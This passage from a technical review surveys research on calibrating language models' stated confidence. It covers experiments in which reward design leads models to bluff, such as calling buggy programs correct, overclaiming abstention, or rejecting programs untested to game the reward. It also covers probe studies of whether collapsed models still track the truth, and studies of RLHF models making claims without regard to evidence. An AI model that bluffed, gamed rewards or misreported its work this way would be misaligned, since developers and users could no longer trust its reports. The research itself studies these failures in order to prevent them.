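Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, starting both from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation, which can itself cause overconfidence. They trained one pair of models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two paragraphs mixed in with distractors. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, so some questions could only be answered by guessing. They trained another pair on 15,000 mathematics problems. The tests on unfamiliar material covered trivia, common sense, science and the other pair's training subject.

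| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (tested on mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
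| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on familiar material and greatly reduced calibration error on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training with the correctness reward made the model's stated confidence worse than the base model's on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the correctness reward had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the RLCR model's was 0.69.

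The prompts differed, however. The RLCR model was trained to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, while the researchers got a confidence number from the RLVR model by adding an unfinished sentence to its output. Giving the RLVR model the full RLCR prompt lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model still reached 0.09 without its written analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

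Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated confidence levels were consistent with each other. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in all its different answers should sum to at most 1. On HotpotQA the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it. An ECE of 0.21 is also still large.

### The claim that accuracy and calibration conflict

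*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy from RLCR and argues that accuracy and calibration inherently conflict to some extent. It proves that, in an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy points against the gradient that lowers calibration error. The proof assumes that the model is more confident, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong.

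In a simple example, the coding agent writes one of two patches with equal probability. It states a confidence of 0.9 in the patch that works and 0.7 in the one that fails. Its average confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.5, so it is overconfident. Making the working patch more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. Making the failing patch more likely lowers average confidence, but it also lowers accuracy.

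However, the proof computes the calibration gradient as if accuracy were fixed, even though the other gradient changes accuracy. If the probability of the working patch rises to 0.6, accuracy also rises to 0.6 and average confidence rises to 0.82, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. More generally, moving probability from wrong to right responses raises accuracy by at least as much as it raises average confidence, because confidence in a right response can exceed confidence in a wrong one by at most 1. For a loss that depends only on the gap, the conflict disappears once accuracy is allowed to change.

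GRPO's credit assignment is a more convincing source of interference. Suppose eight attempts all produce working patches, and seven state 95% confidence while the last states 50%. Under RLCR, the seven each earn 0.9975 and the last earns 0.75. The last attempt therefore has a negative advantage, and the update makes all its tokens less likely, including any sound debugging, even though only its stated confidence was wrong. Under a correctness reward, this group would have caused no update.

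Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), deals with this directly. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage computed from correctness alone. The confidence tokens receive a separate advantage, based on the reward

−|c − t|, where t = ½ (share of the group that is correct) + ½ (1 if this answer is correct, otherwise 0)

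If half the answers in the group are correct, the target t is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. The share of correct answers in the group varies less than a single outcome, and the individual outcome trains the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with each method and averaged the results over five test sets. All the models in this table stated their confidence in words.

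| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

GRPO's accuracy was 60.4% when the model was not asked for a confidence, so DCPO matched it but did not clearly beat it. RLCR lost accuracy mostly on small, hard test sets. On a 500-problem test, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2%, but on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%. Results on programming were similar. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, GRPO had 32.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.39, RLCR had 26.7% and 0.23, and DCPO had 31.4% and 0.22. When Ma and colleagues stopped assigning credit separately in DCPO, its average mathematics accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258, which is the best evidence that the separation helps.

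Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it is based on absolute distance and so is highest when the model states the median of the targets, not their mean. If 60% of a group's answers are right and the model cannot tell which, the targets are 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Their mean is 0.6, but stating 0.8 earns the highest reward. DCPO's ECE was still low, so this distortion did not dominate in practice.

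### Why training can miss an honest optimum

The conflict is compatible with RLCR's theorem because Damani and colleagues describe the best possible outputs, while Ma and colleagues describe the direction of a training step. Even when a reward has the right optimum, training can approach it slowly or reduce accuracy along the way.

One obstacle to calibration is how models state confidence before training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a confidence value that the model rarely states gains probability slowly. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model says "95%" in 99 cases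 out of 100 and "60%" in the other, the average update toward "60%" is only about a twenty-fifth as large as it would be if the model said each half the time.

In their RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it had not learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%. Supervised training on a wide range of confidence values before the reinforcement learning improved both ECE and AUROC and left accuracy about the same. An RLCR-style run in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) did even worse. Over 437 steps on trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged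 from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly.

Shared weights are another obstacle. DCPO separates the credit but applies both updates to one network, so each can still affect the other. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, while GRPO trained the model itself as usual. On five mathematics sets, this arrangement was 9.9 points more accurate than RLCR and 5.0 points more accurate than DCPO. The separate network was also slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.096 against 0.105 and 0.139. But it doesn't change what the model writes, so a user who reads only the model's text doesn't benefit from it.

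These losses are not inevitable. Damani and colleagues found almost none on familiar tasks, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a method that improves calibration while matching or exceeding GRPO's accuracy in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their size seems to depend more on the model, the task and the algorithm than on any general trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

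### Keeping several answers

A single answer with a calibrated confidence of 60% doesn't show which other answers make up the remaining 40%. For a bug with three plausible causes, a developer would want to see all three, with a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. When K is 1, this reduces to RLCR.

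One experiment compared a Qwen3-8B model trained to give three answers at a time with a single-answer RLCR model sampled three times. On medical cases where several diagnoses fit the symptoms, the three-answer model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65 for the single-answer model. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On short programming tasks, training for three answers raised the average number of correct programs per set from 0.89 to 1.38. First-answer accuracy also rose, from 27% to 48%, and the model used half as many tokens.

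In a comparison without confidence rewards, 30 answers from the multi-answer model contained about eight different diagnoses, while 30 from the single-answer model contained about four. Multi-answer training thus counters the collapse onto one answer that expected reward otherwise encourages. However, it preserves the alternatives only within a written list, and the model could still write nearly the same list every time.

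The model's first answer was as well calibrated as the single-answer model's on the medical cases and better calibrated on the programming tasks. Calibration was worse on HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, where ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, which implies that one of the answers must be right, but the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Training did not correct this, apparently because the model rarely tried lower totals.

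### Confidence at each step of an agent's work

All these experiments score one answer at a time. But an agent acts many times before anyone learns whether it succeeded, and users would like an early warning of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter agent write, after every action, its confidence that the whole episode would succeed. When the episode ended, Hathidara used the Brier score to compare each estimate with the final result. For the coding agent, this would mean using the hidden test results to score the "70%" it wrote while still reading files.

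In the household game ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, because failed episodes run longer, and average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so by this measure they were at best slightly better than an agent that always states the same confidence.

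The early steps are more informative. Among the first three steps of each episode, the 10% with the highest confidence came from episodes that succeeded 49% of the time before training and 56–66% afterwards. AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. An agent trained only to format its confidence correctly showed no clear gain.

Hathidara then tested whether the agent had learned to recognize failing attempts or only hard tasks. An agent can score well on AUROC just by being less confident on hard tasks, so Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, this within-task score did not reliably improve, and none of the four versions met the criterion set in advance. In TextWorld, another text game, the score improved over the first three steps but not over the full episode. Each version in ALFWorld had only one training run, and few tasks had both successes and failures,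 so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

If the coding agent knew that it usually fails to fix bugs in a certain library, a developer could use that to decide which tasks to assign it. But when the agent reports that a patch works, the developer needs to know whether that particular patch works, and the ALFWorld agent did not clearly learn to judge individual cases.

### What the stated number refers to

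Most of these training methods reward a number the model writes, and that number may improve without any change in what the model predicts. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, supervised training on the readings of an internal probe brought ECE down to 0.031, starting from the same checkpoint at which reinforcement learning had failed to move the stated confidence. The activations already carried the information, so the model only had to learn to report it. If nothing scores the rest of the report, an agent could also state 60% and still close with "the patch works".

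The agent's stated confidence is also only an estimate of whatever the checker measures. Suppose 60% of the agent's patches work, and the hidden tests pass all of those plus a quarter of the broken ones. Then 70% pass, and a perfectly trained agent will state 70%. Tan and colleagues warn that such evaluation errors can carry over into a model's confidence. And if the agent reports that its patch will be easy to maintain, no test can score that claim with the 1 or 0 that the reward requires.

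## Training experiments: paying for claims that cannot be checked

When a coding agent reports that a patch fails on a particular input, a checker can test the claim in seconds. It often can't confirm a report that the patch works, because passing tests rarely prove that a program has no bugs. If a developer rewards both reports, the agent can choose between a certain reward for saying the patch works and an uncertain one for reporting a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models under such rewards to find out when the models keep reporting bugs and when they call everything correct.

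In the code task, the model reads a short Python function and answers "correct" or "buggy". The reward for "correct" is always b, even if the function has a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function behaves differently from a hidden reference solution. The reward is then r if the counterexample works and zero if it does not.

### When bluffing pays better

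Suppose the program is buggy and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. "Correct" earns b for certain, while "buggy" earns pr on average. In a GRPO group of n answers, of which k say "correct", the expected reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting this from each answer's own expected reward gives the expected advantages:

A("correct") = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

A("buggy") = k/n × (pr − b)

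Whatever the mix, training favors the honest verdict if pr is greater than b and the bluff if pr is smaller, so the baseline prediction is that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. One of the two code models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, started with p = 0.735. With b at 0.3, two of its runs fell on opposite sides of this threshold.

| | r = 0.388 | r = 0.817 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for "buggy" | 0.285 | 0.600 |
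| Reward for "correct" | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| pr/b | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Advantage of "correct" when half the group says it | +0.007 | −0.150 |
| Buggy programs called buggy, before training | 66% | 66% |
| Buggy programs called buggy, after 100 steps | 0% | 74% |

The condition does not depend on the model's belief about the program. Even a model that is certain of a bug gets more reward on average for saying "correct" when r is 0.388 and it finds a working counterexample only 73.5% of the time. Rewarding the two verdicts equally doesn't fix this, because pr/b then equals p, which is below 1 unless the model always finds a working counterexample. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar law for faulty checkers, under which GRPO makes a model worse when the checker accepts bad answers more often than good ones. Rewarding the two verdicts equally in effect accepts every false "correct" but only 73.5%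 of true bug reports.

### Where honesty collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in three settings. For the code task, they took reference solutions to simple programming problems and changed each in one place, for example by swapping a comparison or shifting a range by one. They kept only the changes that made a hidden test fail. Half the training prompts showed buggy programs, and the other half showed correct ones.

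The second setting was Datalog, a simple logic language in which rules derive new facts from given ones. The model had to say whether a goal was derivable. Answering "derivable" for an underivable goal was the bluff, and it received a reward of 0.6. The honest answer for an underivable goal received r if it came with a valid refutation, and a "derivable" answer with a valid proof received 1. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter models in this setting gave the honest verdict on 94% to 99% of underivable goals, so a later fall is clearly an effect of training. The evidence from code is less clear because the coding model already called a third of buggy programs correct before training, presumably because it missed the bugs.

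The third setting was grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could answer "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −λ. Adding λ to every reward gives the same form as before, with a guaranteed λ for abstaining and 1 + λ for a right answer, and the threshold becomes Chow's rule. Because the guaranteed option here is to say "I don't know", a collapsed model falsely claims not to know.

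For each side of the threshold, the table gives the nearest tested ratio at which all runs with a working checker ended the same way. "Depth" is the number of levels in the Datalog proofs. The "sharpened" models had first been trained with a reward only for valid proofs and refutations, which raised p.

| Setting | Starting p | All runs collapsed at pr/b | All runs survived at pr/b |
|---|---|---|---|
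| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, even though the formula has no fitted constant. Four of the six complete brackets contain 1, and the other two lie just below it. The brackets are rough because most of their endpoints come from a single run and the code brackets are wide. A cleaner comparison kept the payoffs fixed and changed the model. With r/b at 1.39, the depth-3 model had a ratio of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs, while the sharpened version had a ratio of 1.07 and survived in all three.

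In the abstention runs, the models learned to answer or abstain on nearly all questions together, depending on the average success rate, rather than apply Chow's rule to each question. With a penalty of about 9.4, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 90% confidence. Both models trained at that penalty abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. With penalties below the threshold, the models kept answering most problems they usually got wrong.

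All these runs used GRPO without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division made forecasts overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that it would lower the threshold for the depth-2 Datalog model from about 1 to 0.77, because it magnifies small differences between rewards. They did not test this in training.

### Improving before the attempts run out

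The baseline treats p as fixed, but a checker that rewards only valid attempts also trains the model to make better ones. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The reward for an unproved "correct" is the second kind of error, because the model can trigger it at any time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) adds that a checker's average error rate at the start of training does not predict how such a run will end. Here, the starting value of p predicted most outcomes, but it mispredicted some runs that started just below the threshold, where p had time to rise.

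While p is below b/r, bluffs have the advantage in every mixed group, so attempts at an honest answer become rarer. If p rises above b/r while attempts are still common, the attempts gain the advantage and become more frequent again. If the attempts disappear first, every group contains only bluffs, all advantages are zero, and the reward cannot bring the attempts back.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call a lottery. It gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the model's starting p, whether or not the refutation was valid. The average reward for an honest verdict was therefore the same at the start as under the checker, but better refutations did not increase it.

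Each of nine matched pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold had one run rewarded using the checker and one rewarded by lottery. Of the checker runs, five survived, two were undecided when training ended, and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. If the type of reward made no difference, a gap in survival this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four checked runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. Their success rate on fresh problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.865, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Of the 12-point rise in validity during training, about 11 points came from better refutations and about 1 from attempting easier problems, which can also raise the success rate.

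Only models close to the threshold can recover this way. At 0.93 one of two checked runs survived, and at 0.80 none did. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of whether refutations improve before attempts disappear. Before the depth-3 runs at 0.92 had finished, they used it to predict that each of the three checked runs had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving within 160 steps and that all three lottery runs would collapse. All three lottery runs did collapse. None of the checked runs had survived, but two were still undecided, at 36% and 47% honest.

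In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold in a maze. An agent could try to reach a goal for a reward of 1 or walk to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. When the reward for the safe square was 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon produced an agent that always went there. With RLOO, the agent learned a useful policy only if the safe square's reward was lower than the agent's current success rate.

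They trace the collapse to gradients that vanish as one outcome takes over, and they change the objective to keep them from vanishing. If c is the value of the safe option, their method maximizes

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log[1 − P(error)]

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight, so training can still move the model back toward attempting the task. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. But in these experiments the developer wants the agent to use the safe option, and nobody has shown that the same objective would stop a model from bluffing.

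### The pull of the correct programs

Runs just above the threshold also departed from the baseline, because they first moved toward bluffing. The coder with a ratio of 1.25 called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 26% after 10 steps and none after 30. By step 100, the share had risen to 39%.

The correct programs in the training data cause this. For those programs, the verdict "correct" earns b, while "buggy" earns nothing because no counterexample can exist. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer "correct", and because the weights are shared, it also becomes more likely to give that answer for buggy programs.

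Bottman and Oblomkov add up the two effects. Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. Groups of answers about that program push its verdict with an average strength proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in pay between the two verdicts. A program on which the model always gives the same verdict exerts no push. Let W₁ be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and W₂ the sum over the correct ones. Let p̃ be the success rate on buggy programs, weighted by h(1 − h). Finally, let s be the strength with which a change learned on correct programs carries over to buggy ones, relative to a change learned on other buggy programs. The total push toward "buggy" on a buggy program is then proportional to

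W₁(p̃r − b) − sW₂b

This is positive only when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = sW₂/W₁

For the coder, p̃ was 0.67, W₂/W₁ was 1.04 and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. At r = 0.51, the buggy programs pushed toward the honest verdict with a strength of 0.67 × 0.51 − 0.3 = 0.04, while the correct programs pushed against it with a strength of 0.89 × 1.04 × 0.3 = 0.28, which is why the honest verdict became less likely at first. Both code models needed a ratio of about 2.1, measured with the plain success rate p, for honesty to rise from the first step.

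*Don't Mask the Environment* found that the average overlap between gradients for acting and for predicting observations was close to zero. The coupling here is much stronger. An s near 1 means an update moves the verdicts on buggy and correct programs almost equally, as if it were adjusting a single general tendency to say "correct".

The pull fades during training. Once the model reliably calls correct programs correct, h(1 − h) is near zero for those programs and κ disappears, leaving the original comparison of pr with b. On depth-2 Datalog, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%.

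Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the coder at 1.25 on buggy programs alone. The dip disappeared, and after 10 steps the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy. But after 30 steps it called every correct program buggy too.

### Paying too much

The spillover also occurs in the other direction. If r is high enough, the push toward "buggy" outweighs the evidence from the correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov used the measured couplings to predict that this would begin at an r between about 2.15 and 2.2, then compared runs at r = 2 and r = 3. Each row of the table shows one run at the end of training.

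| Model | pr/b | Buggy called buggy | Correct called correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Coder | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Coder | 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Coder | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi, before training | – | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| Phi | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 52% |
| Phi | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi | 3 | 87% | 52% | 70% |

Increasing the reward for honesty about bugs led the models to report bugs that did not exist. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Earlier, the share of correct programs they called correct had fallen to 13% for the coder and 30% for Phi.

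Changing the rewards moved the verdicts on the same programs in opposite directions, which indicates a reward-favorable shift. A higher reward for finding bugs made the models only slightly better judges. The average of the two accuracy rates rose by 2 to 4 points at the best ratio tested, while the balance between the verdicts changed greatly.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) found related errors in other models, which were trained to repair buggy programs and rewarded only when unit tests passed. When the models were asked to fix programs that were already correct, the share they left unedited fell from 30.6% to 19.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 26.9% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Like the coder trained on buggy programs alone, these models were given no correct programs during training. A reward that also scored how precisely the model edited the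 faulty lines raised the shares to 48.0% and 45.8%.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reject false mathematical statements, and it learned to tell them from true ones. Before training, it was no more likely to call a false statement false than a true one. Afterwards, it was 27.5 percentage points more likely to do so. However, Bottman and Oblomkov note that the share of true statements it called false also rose, from 38.5% to 51.5%.

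A developer who knows the right verdict during training does not have to reward bluffs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to judge programs, using official test results as the answer key. But when they rewarded only the verdict, the agent could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them, because 85% of the training programs were faulty. Its reward rose while its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one.

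They then withheld most of the reward for rejecting a faulty program unless the agent supplied an input that broke it. A verdict of "Accepted" earned the full reward only when the program passed the official tests. The trained agent's verdicts were 87% accurate, compared with 71% for the untrained agent, and it broke 63% of faulty programs with a valid input, compared with 41%. This method requires an answer key, which is missing when an agent reports on new work that no one can fully test.

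### Starting generously, then cutting the reward

When a developer must reward an unchecked claim, the order of training can also help. If training starts with a phase of generous rewards, the model can improve its counterexamples and settle its verdicts on correct programs. It can then stay honest at a reward level that would have made the starting model bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to a value that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the model's original success rate. The success rate had since risen to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep dip in honesty seen in models trained at the lower r from the start.

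At depth 3, training started from the sharpened model, which served as the product of the generous phase. Three runs at r/b = 1.39 never fell below 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. At the same payoff, the unsharpened model fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%. The generous phase must be only moderately generous, since on code a ratio of 3 produced false reports of bugs.

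The checker mattered here as well. When the generous phase at depth 2 used the lottery instead of the checker, the success rate did not improve. After the cut, when the checker was in place, honesty fell to 29% and then recovered to 83%. Each depth-2 version of the schedule was run only once, and all three depth-3 runs started from the same sharpened model.

### What collapsed models still represent

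A model that calls every goal derivable might have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable, or it might only have stopped reporting the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the depth-2 model before reinforcement learning, using its activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe was 99% accurate. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

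The probe still almost always scored derivable goals higher than underivable ones (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99). This is stronger evidence than retraining the probe would give, because a new probe could find a different direction in the activations. In separate experiments on reasoning and memorization, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that GRPO rotated such directions substantially, with an average cosine of about 0.45 between old and new.

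But underivable goals scored higher in the collapsed models. The original probe classified any goal scoring above 0 as derivable. Underivable goals averaged between −18 and −9 in models that stayed honest, but between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable goals averaged between +22 and +27. The original probe therefore classified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals in the collapsed models as derivable.

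Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The ranking of the scores supports this, since the models clearly kept information about which goals are derivable. But the position of the scores suggests that the models' internal verdicts moved toward the rewarded answer along with their reports. Both can be true, because such a shift can raise the scores of the false cases and still leave them below the true ones.

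It is also unclear what the scores measure. Before training, the model gave the honest verdict on 99% of underivable goals, so the truth and the answer it was about to give were nearly always the same. A probe trained on that model could be tracking either one. The partly collapsed runs suggest that it was not tracking only the final answer. In one, the model gave the honest verdict on only 35% of underivable goals, yet the original probe still classified 87% of all goals correctly, so the model's answers had changed more than the probe's classifications. But this might also have happened because the model kept using the same internal score and started saying "derivable" at a lower value.

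The probe was linear and read only one token position, and the evidence comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model on an artificial task. A depth-3 version gave similar but weaker results, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95 in collapsed models. Across all settings, the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. To establish that the internal verdict is still a belief, researchers would need to show that a collapsed model uses the distinction in a decision where calling the goal derivable earns no reward.

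## Internal evidence: whether the belief or only the report changes

Suppose training has taught the coding agent to write "the patch works" about patches that fail. The agent may now expect the tests to pass, or it may expect them to fail and write the sentence anyway. The report is the same in both cases, so researchers use probes to look for a difference in the network's activations, and they also check the model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, an old probe still ranked the cases correctly, although its scores had shifted toward the rewarded answer. The strength of such evidence depends on what the method can miss.

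### What a probe can miss

To refit a probe, researchers collect activations from the trained model, label them with the correct answers and train a new classifier. If the classifier predicts the labels accurately, the truth is still recoverable from the activations. But it may have learned some other property that happened to match the truth in its training examples.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns reward for telling an ally the true bit and telling a rival the opposite. After training, Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial. A probe trained only on ally trials to detect the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the labels don't determine which of the two the probe learns.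 On rival trials they are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked the true bits perfectly on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

A probe for the coding agent could fail in the same way. In a set of honest reports, "the patch works" and "the agent is about to write 'works'" have identical labels. To separate them, researchers need reports they already know are false, and they may not have any if nobody has caught the agent making a false report.

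Researchers can instead freeze a probe trained before reinforcement learning and apply it afterwards. If the probe still works, the model encodes the property in much the same way as before, but if it fails, the model may just encode the information differently. A change of formatting alone can make a frozen probe less accurate. In tests on networks with random weights, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that removing the numbering from the text lowered a frozen probe's accuracy from 21–29% to 11–12%.

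Refitted and frozen probes can give nearly opposite results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts for the game without changing its weights. On rival trials, probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. But freezing is not always safer, because in a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, frozen probes scored as low as 0.282 and refitted probes as high as 1.000.

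### How far training moves a probe's direction

*Beyond Fixed Directions* compared a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to a public version trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Probes fitted separately to each model distinguished 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, although the two probe directions were about 64 degrees apart. If training rotates all the activations, a refitted probe rotates with them and loses no accuracy, while the old probe still uses the direction that held the information before training.

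Part of that angle may come from how the directions were fitted. When the groups are this easy to separate, many directions separate them perfectly. Even within the base model, two methods of computing the direction gave results with a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 in one middle layer. But the activations also changed. Their average cosine similarity before and after GRPO, for the same prompt, was 0.99 in the first layer and 0.49 in the last. The experiment concerned kinds of question, not truth, and a classifier using only word frequencies already had an AUROC of 0.99. It therefore shows that a fixed probe can become outdated, but not that GRPO rotates a model's representation of truth.

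Other training has changed models' internal directions much less. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's score for answering from the supplied context from 0.577 to 0.961, while the direction for this behavior kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 to the original. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for detecting harmful requests still worked on models trained to imitate another model's output, even though the representation had rotated.

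Researchers can also correct for the drift in activations by running the same inputs through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, without using labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that a linear map with a shift restored probe performance in all nine cases tested, while a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. If an old probe fails on the coding agent but works after this correction, the agent has probably re-encoded the information rather than lost it.

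### Claims that stopped following the evidence

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with its estimated beliefs before and after RLHF. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth. Their main task, Marketplace, has 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a user sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant about a feature, such as 5G. The researchers varied whether the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this unknown.

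The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed about the feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

| What the assistant's data showed | "Yes" before | Unsure before | "No" before | "Yes" after | Unsure after | "No" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
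| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues summarized the change with Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association between what the assistant observed and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

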